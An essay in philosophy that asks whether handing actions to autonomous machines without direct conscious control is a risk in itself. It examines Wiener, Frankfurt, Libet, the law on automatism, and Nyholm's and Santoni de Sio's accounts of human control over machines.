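# Is Handing Action to Machines Without Conscious Control a Risk in Itself?

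## The question and the argument behind it

Delegation means handing an action to another person or a machine while keeping the aim it serves. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address delegates the driving, and so does someone who enters the address into a self-driving car. Such a car is an autonomous machine, meaning one that selects and carries out actions without a person operating it at the time. Warehouse robots and programs that answer a firm's email are other examples. Many people are uncomfortable with this lack of control even when the machine works well, which raises a philosophical question. Is the lack of control itself a risk, whatever the machine does and however reliable it is, or is it a risk only to the extent that it makes harm more likely?

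Much depends on what "control" means. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that control can be more or less direct. A driver turning a steering wheel directly controls where the car goes as it moves, while someone who tells a willing chauffeur where to turn controls it indirectly, through somebody else. People also have both kinds of control over themselves. They can normally raise an arm just by deciding to, but they can't simply decide to be in a good mood, so they put on some jazz or go for a run and hope that it works. Conscious control is direct control exercised with awareness of what one is doing while doing it. A driver who turns into her own street while planning dinner may have direct control without conscious control.

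Setting a machine's limits in advance also counts as indirect control. So a person who delegates to a machine may give up all direct conscious control and still keep a good deal of indirect control.

### The worry in Turing and Wiener

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) raised an early form of the worry in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species ...". In this scenario people keep the off switch and no machine has to hurt anyone, but people still lose rank. Turing listed this among the "irrational" reasons for disliking the idea of a thinking machine, though he went on to call the prospect a danger that could well cause anxiety. He also said that people can give a machine orders without knowing what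 will result, just as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination.

Turing went further in another radio talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected the machines, at some stage, "to take control", which is closer to what people now mean by losing control of AI.

Later writers often quote the version of the argument given by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts so fast and irrevocably that people don't have the data to step in before it finishes. He concluded that anyone who uses such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is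 the one they really want.

This condition concerns interference rather than awareness, and several of Wiener's examples involve people who know what is happening. A driver sees a wall, but the car hits it before he can react and stop. The sorcerer's apprentice watches the enchanted broom carry in water until his master comes home; Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the stopping spell, he might have drowned first. In other examples, people lack the information to know in time that they should intervene, so a switch would not help them. The owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Schwarz,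 in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, also takes Wiener's concern to be human control that falls behind the pace of the machine.

Wiener's warning is also conditional. If people cannot interfere with a machine, they must give it the right purpose, because it will carry out a mistaken one to the end. This is a good reason to fear uncontrolled machines, but it comes entirely from what the machines might do. The passage does not support the idea that a machine with exactly the right purpose would still be a risk merely because nobody could stop it.

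### The argument

Anyone who thinks delegation is a risk in itself therefore needs an argument that Wiener did not supply. The simplest such argument has three premises.

1. Whoever delegates an action to a machine lacks direct conscious control over its performance.
2. Whoever lacks direct conscious control over an action lacks control over it.
3. Lacking control over an action that could do harm is itself a risk.

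It follows that delegating a potentially harmful action to a machine is a risk in itself. None of the premises depends on the machine's accident record, so the conclusion would apply to excellent machines as well as bad ones. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. If a person consciously steered the machine as it acted, she would be operating it rather than delegating action to it.

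Premise 2 looks much weaker. The chauffeur's passenger has no direct control over the car, but it would be odd to say that he has no control over where it goes. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Luck as Risk*, gives the example of a sufficiently vigilant pilot with the autopilot on. She has no causal influence on the flight at that moment, but the aircraft is not beyond her control, because she can take over if she needs to. People also often use machines to get more control over a task. Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, starts from the observation that technologies people introduce to improve their control then make them fear that machines are taking control away. If premise 2 were true, this fear would always be correct about the delegated action, because delegating it would leave the person with no control over it.

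A defender could fall back on the weaker premise that anyone who cannot intervene in an action lacks control over it. This is much more plausible, but the argument would then apply only to machines of the kind Wiener described, and it would no longer be about conscious control.

The argument is also odd in that premises 2 and 3 do not mention machines. A passenger lacks direct conscious control over a chauffeur's driving, and driving can do harm, so hiring a chauffeur would be a risk in itself for the same reason. Someone might accept that, but anyone who wants a conclusion about machines in particular has to find a relevant difference between the machine and the chauffeur. The obvious candidate is that the chauffeur is aware of what he is doing.

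### Independent of which outcomes?

According to Premise 3, the lack of control is a risk "itself", which suggests a risk that exists independently of outcomes. That phrase has two senses, and it is easy to shift from the harmless one to the contentious one without noticing.

Take a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. She still took a risk. How the crossing turned out makes no difference to that, because a risk is a matter of what could happen, and it is there before anything does. A common way to measure risk has this built in. It multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the products:

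$$R = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

The formula does not include the harm that actually occurred. In this sense every risk is independent of its outcome, and that claim needs no argument.

Moral philosophers have their own reason to separate the risk someone takes from its result. The encyclopedia entry *Moral Luck* discusses the Control Principle, roughly that people are open to moral assessment only for what is in their control, and notes that everyday moral judgement constantly departs from it. If two drivers run the same light in the same way and only one kills a pedestrian, the Control Principle implies that neither driver is morally better than the other, because neither controlled whether a pedestrian stepped out. Most people would still judge the driver who killed someone far more harshly.

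The contentious claim is that risk can also be independent of the *probabilities* of outcomes, so that two actions could carry the same chances of the same harms and one could still be riskier. The red-light example doesn't support this, because running a red light is risky in that it raises the probability of a collision. Someone who argues from "she took a risk although nothing happened" to "the machine is a risk although it is perfectly safe" has moved from a case where no harm occurred to one where there is no chance of harm.

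### Three readings of "in itself"

The conclusion can mean at least three things, and they call for different kinds of support.

On the conceptual reading, to be at risk is to lack control over a possible harm. Philosophers have several competing theories of risk, and Broncano-Berrocal defends one of this type. He holds that an event is risky for someone if and only if it is beyond that person's control and would damage their interests. The definition does not mention probability, so it makes risk independent of outcomes in the contentious sense, which strongly supports premise 3. But Broncano-Berrocal was looking for the notion of risk that best explains luck, and he sets aside whether it is correct as an account of risk in its own right. His notion of control also includes the kind the watchful pilot has, so anyone who uses his theory to support premise 3 also takes on a reason to reject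 premise 2.

The moral reading holds that there is something wrong with exposing people to a machine that nobody controls, even if the machine never hurts them. Schwarz makes a related argument about war, that digital military technology, including AI, makes the people who use it less able to act and decide as moral agents. If she is right, this loss could remain even with a weapon that never picked the wrong target. But it is a loss to the people who delegate, and it is a separate question whether the people the weapon is used against have a complaint of their own.

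The causal reading, which is the easiest to believe, is that delegation tends to make harm more likely or more severe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that permission to act directly, rather than only recommend an action, can change how fast, how far-reaching and how reversible the consequences are, and removes an opportunity for prior review. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces a more modest example from the software company Salesforce, in which an automated exchange might send out emails that no sales manager has reviewed or approved. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds a slower mechanism, in which users come to rely too heavily on automated suggestions and their oversight gets worse. These claims can all be tested against evidence. But a tendency has exceptions, such as a machine with a good enough record,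 so the causal reading hardly justifies calling delegation a risk "in itself".

People who work on AI risk do not always keep these readings apart. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, includes a category called "Loss of human agency and autonomy". The category seems to be causal, because its definition lists what may happen when humans delegate key decisions to AI systems: people may feel disempowered, become unable to shape a fulfilling life, or lose mental ability from disuse. These harms fall mainly on the people who have lost control. But the definition lists the delegation first, before any of these effects, which makes delegation look like a risk in itself.

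### Two vans

Suppose two delivery vans work the same streets. Each has a one-in-a-million chance per trip of injuring someone, and the injuries would be equally serious. An attentive person drives the first van. The second drives itself, and nobody can intervene, on board or remotely, once it has set off. The dispute is over whether anything is still worse about the second van.

The injury records would not distinguish the two vans. Over a million trips, each would cause one injury on average, and the chance of at least one injury would be $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 63 per cent. On the causal reading, the vans are equally risky. The human driver's figure of one in a million already reflects her ability to brake when a child runs out, so treating that ability as a further advantage would count it twice.

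The case stipulates the probabilities, so it sets aside doubts about whether the figure for the second van is right. In real life, such doubts may explain much of the unease, and they are reasonable, since a new machine has a shorter record than human drivers do.

A supporter of the conceptual reading can still call the second van riskier, but must then say whose control is missing. The pedestrian controls neither van. The dispatcher steers neither, since she has delegated one trip to an employee and the other to a machine. Only the first van's driver has direct conscious control over anything, and it is not obvious why the driver's control should change the pedestrian's risk once the odds are equal. The moral reading can more easily distinguish the vans. Perhaps the pedestrian can object to sharing the street with something that nobody is able to stop, or to having nobody who would answer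 for an injury.

The second van also differs from the first in two ways, since it has no conscious driver and nobody can stop it. Suppose a third van, with the same odds, drives itself while an alert supervisor watches and can halt it in time. Under premise 2 this van is as uncontrolled as the second, because nobody steers it, but under Wiener's condition it belongs with the first. Wiener's grouping seems better, and if it is, the power to step in matters more than conscious steering. Premise 2 may even require more than the first van's driver can provide, because an attentive driver does not attend to every movement of her hands and feet.

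## How much of ordinary human action is under conscious control

People do a great deal without being aware of how they do it, and much of this looks well controlled. This seems to conflict with premise 2, according to which anyone who lacks direct conscious control over an action lacks control over it, since the premise should also hold for people acting without a machine.

### Reflexes, habits and skills

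Being aware of a movement is different from being able to stop it, as even reflexes show. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient sees and feels her leg kick but can't stop it. She also can't stop her pupils from widening in the dark, and she doesn't notice them widening. People rarely notice their breathing, yet they can hold their breath if they want to. So awareness of a movement is not enough for control over it, and breathing suggests that awareness may not be necessary either.

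Habits are more like breathing than like the knee jerk, because people usually carry them out without attention but can interrupt them. *How We Use Our Expectations*, a textbook chapter on social cognition, gives riding a bike and operating a television remote as examples of things people learn with effort and then do almost without thinking. Someone who locks her front door every morning knows she is leaving the house, but she may not notice her hand turning the key, which is why she sometimes goes back to check. She could have stopped at any point, but only if something had prompted her to. A man who means to call at the post office may drive past it out of habit. He is able to turn off, but the thought doesn't come to him in time.

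Skilled performance also runs largely without attention to its parts. *Brain States and Consciousness*, a textbook chapter, notes that learner drivers have to concentrate on the car and the traffic, but that with practice driving becomes semiautomatic and they can attend to other things. A concert pianist hears the phrase she is playing but is seldom aware of individual fingers, and she may well stumble if she starts to watch them. She can break off within a beat or so, though she probably can't stop a finger that is already on its way down. A beginner picking out a tune is more aware of each movement but has less control over the piano, so control over an action doesn't require awareness of every movement in it.

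A defender of premise 2 can answer that the pianist is at least aware that she is playing. This is a fair point, so the best test is a case where even this general awareness seems to be missing.

### Armstrong's driver

The philosopher David Malet Armstrong described a man who, after driving for a very long time without a break, suddenly "comes to" and realises that he has covered a long distance without any awareness of what he was doing. Armstrong argues that the driver must have perceived the road, since otherwise "the car would be in a ditch", but was not aware of perceiving it (reproduced in Futility Closet, 2019).

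Philosophers disagree about whether the driver consciously experienced the road. Schwitzgebel (2007) asks whether the driver might have had no conscious experience of it. He notes that many psychologists think a very brief image can influence what people do later even if they never consciously see it, though he grants that absent-minded driving isn't exactly like that. The driver may also have seen the road consciously and forgotten it moments later. If so, he had conscious control all along, and the case doesn't test premise 2.

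But if he really was unaware, premise 2 implies that nobody controlled the car for all those miles. That is hard to believe, because he kept to his lane and used the brake and clutch. He could probably also have braked for a red light, and might well have "come to" as he did so. His control was worse than it should have been, since drivers whose minds wander vary their speed more, follow the car in front more closely and leave a smaller safety margin when they brake. Awareness evidently improves control, but premise 2 implies that a driver without it has no control at all.

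### Frankfurt's coasting driver

Armstrong's driver was doing something to the car, but Harry Frankfurt argued in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that a person can control a movement without doing anything to it. Many philosophers hold that a bodily movement is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions caused it in the right way. Frankfurt thought they were wrong to focus on what came before the movement, because the important thing is the agent's relation to the movement while it is happening.

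On his account, as Carter explains, a movement is purposive when something corrects it each time an outside force threatens to push it off course, and the correction has a different source from the disturbance. An action is a purposive movement that the agent herself guides. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to compensate, which is purposive but not an action, because a mechanism in her body guides the movement and she does not.

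In one example, a driver whom Carter calls Al is coasting downhill under gravity alone. Al is happy with the car's speed and direction, so he may never touch the wheel or the brake. For Frankfurt, Al is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. The watchful pilot with the autopilot on, from Broncano-Berrocal's work on luck, has the same kind of control.

Now suppose that the brakes and steering have failed without Al's knowing it, and that the car happens to roll exactly where he wants. He is as attentive as before and feels just as much in charge, but he no longer controls the car, because he cannot intervene. People can be wrong about whether they have that ability.

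Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's guidance account is incompatible with an example from Frankfurt's own 1969 paper. In the example, a man does something for his own reasons while a bystander waits to force him to do it if he wavers. The man could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. But if guiding an action requires the power to intervene in it, the bystander has taken that power away, and it is no longer clear that the man is acting at all. *The Guidance Theory of Action*, a critical review from 2021, finds problems in later theories that build on Frankfurt's. It prefers the approach of Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people normally know what they are intentionally doing without observing it.

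Anscombe's view brings a kind of awareness back in, but it probably doesn't support premise 2. She had in mind the knowledge a person expresses in answering the question "What are you doing?", and an absent-minded driver could probably answer "driving home" at once, even if he hadn't been attending to the road.

### Four marks of automatic processes

Psychologists also have reasons to separate awareness from control. Older theories treated each mental process as either wholly automatic or wholly controlled. Bargh (1994), in *The four horsemen of automaticity*, instead described four features that can make a process automatic: the person is unaware of it, she did not intend it, it is efficient and so takes little attention, or she cannot control it. He argued that complex social processes typically have some of these features and lack others.

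The examples above support this. The knee jerk is unintended and cannot be stopped, but the patient is fully aware of it. Absent-minded driving takes little attention and may happen without awareness, but the driver intended the journey and can end it. A practised typist doesn't attend to the keys, but she intends the word and could stop after any letter. Bargh's own examples include stereotypes that come to mind without intention or awareness, just from seeing a member of some group. A person who learns that this happens to her can still take more care over what she says next.

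Bargh also classified automatic processes by what it takes to start them. Preconscious processes, such as stereotyping, need only a trigger in the environment, while goal-dependent ones run only when the person has a suitable goal. Absent-minded driving is presumably goal-dependent, since people don't drive without having set out to go somewhere.

Premise 2 relies on an inference from one of these features, the absence of awareness, to another, the absence of control. If a process can have one feature without the other, as Bargh described, this inference is invalid, and a defender of premise 2 needs another reason to think that the two always occur together.

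### Libet's experiment

Some people think neuroscience has already shown that conscious control is an illusion, even in the most deliberate actions. They usually have in mind an experiment that Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. It used the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that scalp electrodes detect before voluntary movements. Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered it in 1965, and it can begin a second or more before the movement.

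Libet's participants watched a dial that moved quickly round a clock face. In each trial they made one simple movement whenever they felt like it, without planning when, and then reported where the dial had been when they first became aware of the urge to move. On average, people in such experiments date the urge to 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement. The readiness potential started at least 300 milliseconds before the urge. Many readers concluded that the brain decides to move unconsciously, and that the feeling of deciding comes too late to affect the movement.

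Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation of the build-up. They supposed that activity in the brain's movement system drifts up and down at random and that a movement starts when the activity crosses a threshold. In a standard form of this model, the activity $x$ changes in each short interval $\Delta t$ by

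$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here $I$ is a constant input that comes from the task of moving at some point soon, $k$ is the rate at which activity decays, $\xi$ is a random number and $c$ sets the size of the noise. Without noise, $x$ would settle at $I/k$. If that level is slightly below the threshold, the input alone never produces a movement, and the participant moves when a random fluctuation raises $x$ above the threshold.

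This explains why the readiness potential looks like preparation. Each value of $x$ depends on the one before, so the fluctuations rise and fall gradually. Experimenters line up their recordings by the moment of movement, which selects only the stretches in which a fluctuation climbed to the threshold, and averaging these produces a smooth rise. Similar fluctuations that fell short of the threshold were not followed by a movement, so they are missing from the average. Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters from how long participants waited before moving, and with those same parameters the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential ($r^2 = 0.96$).

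They also tested a new prediction. If activity is always drifting, it should sometimes be near the threshold by chance when a signal to move comes, and those responses should be quick. In a version of the task called *Libetus interruptus*, a click sometimes sounded at a random moment and participants had to press the button as fast as they could. As predicted, the fastest third of responses followed the same kind of build-up, which began well before the click. Participants couldn't have been preparing for the click, because they couldn't predict it. If it caught them just as they were about to move, they said "coincidence", and the researchers excluded those trials.

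Schurger and colleagues say that the readiness potential could reflect fluctuations with no goal behind them, but that their study does not prove that it does. The question is still open. *Probing for intentions* (2025) reports that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, but describes its role in starting actions as contested. Recordings vary less from trial to trial before self-initiated actions than before cued ones, which suggests some consistent preparation. The accumulator model can reproduce that pattern with the extra assumption that the noise falls before self-initiated actions.

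A simpler reason not to draw large conclusions from Libet's result is that his participants had agreed to make the movement before the trial began. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that their conscious intention to move came before the readiness potential, so at most their awareness of the exact moment lagged behind it. The conscious decision to move "now" may also play some part as the activity crosses the threshold. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) notes that the accumulator model allows this, though it is unclear what such a decision would contribute if the moment of crossing is random.

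Whether premise 2 holds depends largely on how much "conscious control" requires. A participant who presses a button on purpose has direct control and is aware of what she is doing, and Libet's timings don't show otherwise. The experiment challenges only the more demanding idea that a conscious decision must set off each movement at the moment it starts. If premise 2 means this, it faces a problem on either reading of the data. Whether an unconscious decision or a random fluctuation fixed the moment, the participant would count as having no control over a button press that she made deliberately and could have declined to make.

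The experiments also provide little evidence about stopping a movement. Libet himself thought people could veto a movement after feeling the urge to make it. Schurger and colleagues allow for this too. They compare crossing the threshold to tipping the first domino in a row, where someone quick enough can still stop the row falling by removing a domino further along.

### Levy and Shepherd

A better case for consciousness comes from moral philosophy. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy argued that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral significance. On his account, when a person is conscious of something, the information becomes available to many parts of her mind at once, so she can check what she is about to do against the rest of what she believes and cares about. Information she is not conscious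 of may still guide her movements, but through narrower routines that are much less sensitive to her other reasons. Levy concludes that the resulting behaviour doesn't express her values as a whole, and that she lacks the control over it that responsibility requires.

In "The Contours of Control" (2014), Joshua Shepherd holds that, roughly, an agent has control to the extent that she can bring her behaviour into line with her intention, repeatedly and across a wide range of circumstances. A good archer has more control than a lucky one because she would still have hit the target in a slightly stronger wind. On this account, awareness may help an agent control her behaviour, but control does not require it.

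Levy's and Shepherd's views conflict less than they might seem to. Levy counts information as conscious if it is guiding what people do and they could easily call it to mind, so they don't have to attend to each movement. On his view, an experienced driver who is thinking about dinner normally knows enough about what she is doing to be responsible for it. Shepherd can accept that someone may be very good at carrying out an intention while missing a fact that makes it wrong. For example, a nurse who doesn't know that a colleague has swapped the vials can give an injection with perfect technique, but she doesn't control whether she poisons the patient.

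Levy's argument therefore supports a weaker version of premise 2, that people lack responsible control over features of an action they know nothing about. This is plausible, but it concerns what people know about the action. Steering something directly is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing everything about it that matters morally.

### Automatism in the courts

Courts have had to decide whether people were consciously controlling what they did. The law calls behaviour without such control automatism, and it is a complete defence to a criminal charge. Lord Denning gave a description that judges still cite, in a Northern Irish case that went to the House of Lords in the 1960s. It covers spasms, reflexes and convulsions, in which the muscles act without any control by the mind, and also the acts of someone "who is not conscious of what he is doing", as in concussion or sleepwalking.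 The second part of this description looks like a legal version of premise 2.

The best-known example is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992). On 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks drove 23 kilometres to the house of his parents-in-law, with whom he had been on excellent terms, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had killed two people. Five medical experts testified that he had been sleepwalking throughout the attack, and the prosecution called nobody to contradict them. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on the ground that criminal law should punish only those who act voluntarily.

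Parks and Armstrong's driver both drove a long way, apparently without awareness, and both must have responded to the road. But Parks seems to have had less control, which suggests that control depends on something other than awareness. An expert at his trial said that he could not have stopped what he was doing. Another testified that in that stage of sleep the part of the brain that governs thinking and voluntary movement is effectively in a coma, while older structures handle movement more or less by reflex. In Frankfurt's terms, Parks's driving was purposive in the way that the widening of a pupil is, but he was not guiding it.

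In 1993 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a lorry driver very like Armstrong's, who had hit vehicles on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. His defence was that the monotony of a long straight road had put him in a trance-like state of "driving without awareness". The court held that such a state could not support a defence of automatism because it did not involve the total destruction of voluntary control, according to The Independent's notes of judgments. The driver's own expert accepted that people in this condition can steer, and can usually react and return to full awareness when something significant happens. On this ruling, a driver with little or no awareness can still be criminally liable because he has kept some control. Premise 2 is incompatible with this distinction between awareness and control.

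These cases should be treated with caution because the law on automatism is untidy. *The Ontario Court of Appeal Takes a New Look at Automatism* quotes an earlier Canadian definition that depends on whether the person is conscious of what he is doing and does not mention total loss of control. In the English case of *Burgess*, a man who struck a sleeping friend with a video recorder, apparently while sleepwalking, received an insanity verdict, whereas Parks went free. The Canadian court attributed the difference to the medical evidence. Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism*, thought that the judgment in *Parks* had clarified neither the test for automatism nor where sleepwalking falls under it. According to the Law Commission's *The defence of insanity*, the English case law is incoherent and produces results that run counter to common sense. Still, the cases show that judges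 can distinguish unawareness from loss of control, even if they haven't always done so consistently.

Under English law, people may lose the defence of automatism if they could reasonably have foreseen that something they did or failed to do would bring it on, such as drinking on top of certain medicines or skipping meals while taking insulin. For some offences, the courts ask whether the person actually realised the danger. In *Bailey*, a diabetic man attacked someone after taking insulin without enough food, and the court did not treat him as reckless because there was no evidence that he knew what might happen. But the defence failed for a driver who had a severe attack of low blood sugar at the wheel, because he had had an accident in that state three months earlier and should not have been driving.

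Criminal courts normally judge what a person did at a particular moment, so the rule is something of an exception. Jahangir, Child and Crombag explain that without it, defendants could arrange their own defences and then rely on them. Philosophers make a similar distinction. Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, calls responsibility "direct" when it does not have to be traced from an earlier action. The diabetic driver's responsibility was traced from his decision to set out. He couldn't steer properly when he crashed, but he could have chosen not to drive, so he had indirect control over whether he would be at the wheel in that condition. The court didn't need to treat a lack of control as wrong in itself, because he had good reason to know that losing control could kill someone.

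### What premise 2 would imply about people

If premise 2 were true, the main argument would apply to much more than machines. Bargh and Chartrand argue in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being* that people's capacity for conscious, intentional control is quite limited, so most moment-to-moment mental life must run without it. If they are right, and most of what people do is not under direct conscious control, premise 2 implies that people have no control over most of what they do. Premise 3 then implies that any of those actions that could do harm is a risk in itself, including carrying hot coffee down the stairs, chopping onions and driving to work by the usual route.

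Other researchers have failed to reproduce some well-known experiments from Bargh's line of work, in which reading certain words was supposed to change people's behaviour without their noticing. The evidence that most ordinary action happens without conscious control may therefore be weak. But the argument doesn't depend on those experiments, because it needs only the many ordinary habits and skills that nobody disputes are automatic.

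A defender could accept the conclusion and say that human action is full of intrinsic risk. Nothing obviously contradicts this, but it would make the original claim much less interesting, because delegating an action would often replace one intrinsic risk with another. Of the two delivery vans with equal accident rates, the one with a human driver would also be a risk in itself whenever she drove out of habit.

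The more promising reply is that a person's habitual actions are her own in a way that a machine's actions are not, because she can interrupt her habits and her own reasons shaped them. A driver who brakes without thinking once decided to learn to drive, practised braking for good reasons, and would override the habit if she noticed ice.

The point about interruption is true of many habits, but not of every action. A driver can't interrupt a sneeze, and probably can't stop the last stage of a quick movement either. Interruption also depends on noticing that something is wrong, which absent-minded people are bad at and people who supervise machines find difficult too. The claim about reasons is less secure. It fits driving and piano playing, which people choose to learn, but nobody chose the stereotypes that come to mind automatically, and people pick up many of their manners and fears in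 childhood without having reasons for them. Someone who snaps at her children exactly as her mother did may be able to stop, but she had no reason for forming the habit.

The reply works for a large and important class of habits, and it explains well why chopping onions is not out of control. But accepting it means giving up premise 2. If the driver's habit is under control because she can interrupt it and formed it for good reasons, then an action can be under control without direct conscious control, and the argument about delegation fails as it stands. Its defender would have to show that someone who delegates to a machine also lacks these other kinds of control. That may be true of a machine that nobody can stop and nobody properly understood when they started it, but it is much less obvious for a machine that its user chose for good reasons, set limits for, and can switch off.

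## What kind of control remains when a machine acts for someone

If a person can control a delegated action much as she controls a habit, premise 2 is false of delegation too. Whether she has such control depends on what control involves besides steering.

### Five dimensions of control

Besides distinguishing direct from indirect control, Nyholm observes that control can be more or less robust. A skilled driver stays in control of her car in bad weather and when tired, while a less skilled one may need a dry road and to be well rested. People can easily overestimate how robust their control over a machine is, because they usually try it out in orderly surroundings first. An AI system may be much harder to control in the real world than it was in the laboratory.

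Nyholm also observes that control has several dimensions, so someone can have a lot of it in one respect and little in another. He lists five, without claiming that there are no more:

1. alignment, or whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions
2. understanding, or how well and in how much detail one knows how it works
3. monitoring, or whether one can keep track of what it is doing
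4. intervention, or whether one can step in, and how precisely, often and easily
5. the ability to change, update or stop it

A person who had all of these fully, in every circumstance, would have as much control as anyone can. People rarely do, and often several people each have a share, as in a hospital where a doctor sets the dose on an infusion pump, a nurse watches it, and only a technician knows how it works.

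Direct conscious control, which is not a separate dimension on this list, is closest to intervention at its most extreme, where a person steers continuously and knows she is doing so. Someone who delegates gives up that control, but she may still be able to step in occasionally, and she may lose nothing on the other four dimensions.

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much control the delegating person has in one typical version of each case. Nyholm does not rate particular cases. In the versions rated here, the dog's owner is within earshot, nobody can reach the van once it has set off, and the software agent reads and answers a firm's customer email by itself.

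| Case | Alignment | Understanding | Monitoring | Intervention | Changing or stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High | High | Medium | High | High |
| Guard dog | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Chauffeur | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Autopilot with an attentive pilot | High | High | High | High | High |
| Self-driving van with nobody aboard | High | Low | Low | None | None until it returns |
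| Software agent | Medium | Low | Medium, mostly afterwards | Low | High, but sent email stays sent |

The people who delegate in these cases don't steer what happens. A householder may not even notice the boiler coming on, but it would be strange to say she has no control over her living room's temperature. Her control isn't very robust, since a lamp next to the thermostat is enough to leave the room cold, but she can find out what has gone wrong and move the lamp.

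The owner has less control over the guard dog than over the thermostat, even though the dog is conscious and the thermostat presumably isn't. The dog may bite the postman as readily as a burglar, its owner can only guess what sets it off, and retraining it could take weeks. So handing a task to something conscious doesn't by itself give a person more control.

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because it isn't obvious how much understanding makes up for a missing off switch. A more cautious rule is that one arrangement gives more control than another if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. By this rule, the pilot has more control than the chauffeur's passenger, who can't grab the wheel, and far more than the van's dispatcher. But the rule doesn't rank the van against the software agent, because the van follows its instructions more reliably and the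 software agent is easier to shut down. Premise 2 doesn't account for any of these differences.

The van is the strongest case for premise 2. During the trip the dispatcher can't see much, can't step in and can't call the van back. Her one high rating is for alignment, and alignment alone doesn't look like control. Good weather suits everyone at a picnic, but none of them controls it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives a less obvious example. A man with misguided ideas about his ideal partner uses a dating app and signs up for an experiment he doesn't understand. The app gives him the match its algorithm rates as the worst possible, and it is the first one that works. The app acted in his interest, but he had no meaningful control over it, because he would have turned the match down if he had known how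 it was chosen.

Unlike the people at the picnic, the dispatcher controls where the van goes, because it would have gone somewhere else if she had entered another address. But if a road floods on the way, she has no say in what the van does next. Premise 2 gives roughly the right answer about the events of the trip, but for the wrong reason, since the pilot isn't steering either.

A chauffeur's passenger can control the route even if he has never learned to drive, so his control doesn't depend on being able to take the wheel. The pilot does have direct control in reserve, and that may be what matters in his case.

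### Tracking and tracing

Nyholm's list does not specify how much control is enough. Theories of meaningful human control are meant to answer this, at least where the concern is whether people are still responsible for what a system does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control over the use of force but did not agree on what that involved. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define such control so that engineers could design for it.

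They deny that having a person "in the loop" is enough for meaningful control. An operator whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but she may lack the information or the options to do anything else. Even someone whose deliberate action helps cause the result may lack meaningful control if she has no idea what the system can do.

For a better account, they adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On Frankfurt's account, guidance depends on whether the agent is ready and able to step in, whereas Fischer and Ravizza look at the process that led to the action. They hold people responsible for what they do if that process can recognise strong reasons and respond to them in a wide enough range of circumstances, and if the process is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble in the street may know that he should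 go out to help, but be unable to respond to that reason because of his phobia. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons well, but the reasons are another person's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Both apply to a whole system of people and machines.

The tracking condition says that the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. To spell out what it is to respond to a fact, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let $P$ be the statement that there are children near a target, and let $M(P)$ mean that the system reports this. The system tracks $P$ only if

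$$P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; M(P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg P \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \neg M(P)$$

The box and arrow mean "if the first were the case, the second would be". So besides reporting correctly today, the system would also have to report correctly if the facts were different. No real system does this every time, so people have to decide how reliable a system must be for a particular task.

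One of their examples is an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and then labelled new photographs correctly. But it was responding to snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it wasn't tracking wolves.

Responding to human reasons works in the same way. The system would act differently if the relevant people had good reason to want it to. These people may be its operators, its designers, or the legislators who wrote the traffic rules that a self-driving car follows.

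The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The diabetic driver's responsibility for his crash traced back to his own earlier decision to set out, but when a machine is involved, responsibility may trace back to someone else. For example, airline pilots normally defer to collision-avoidance systems in a split-second emergency. A pilot who never checked whether the system would let him do what he ought to do may be responsible for a later collision. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed to do their part, the responsibility may be theirs.

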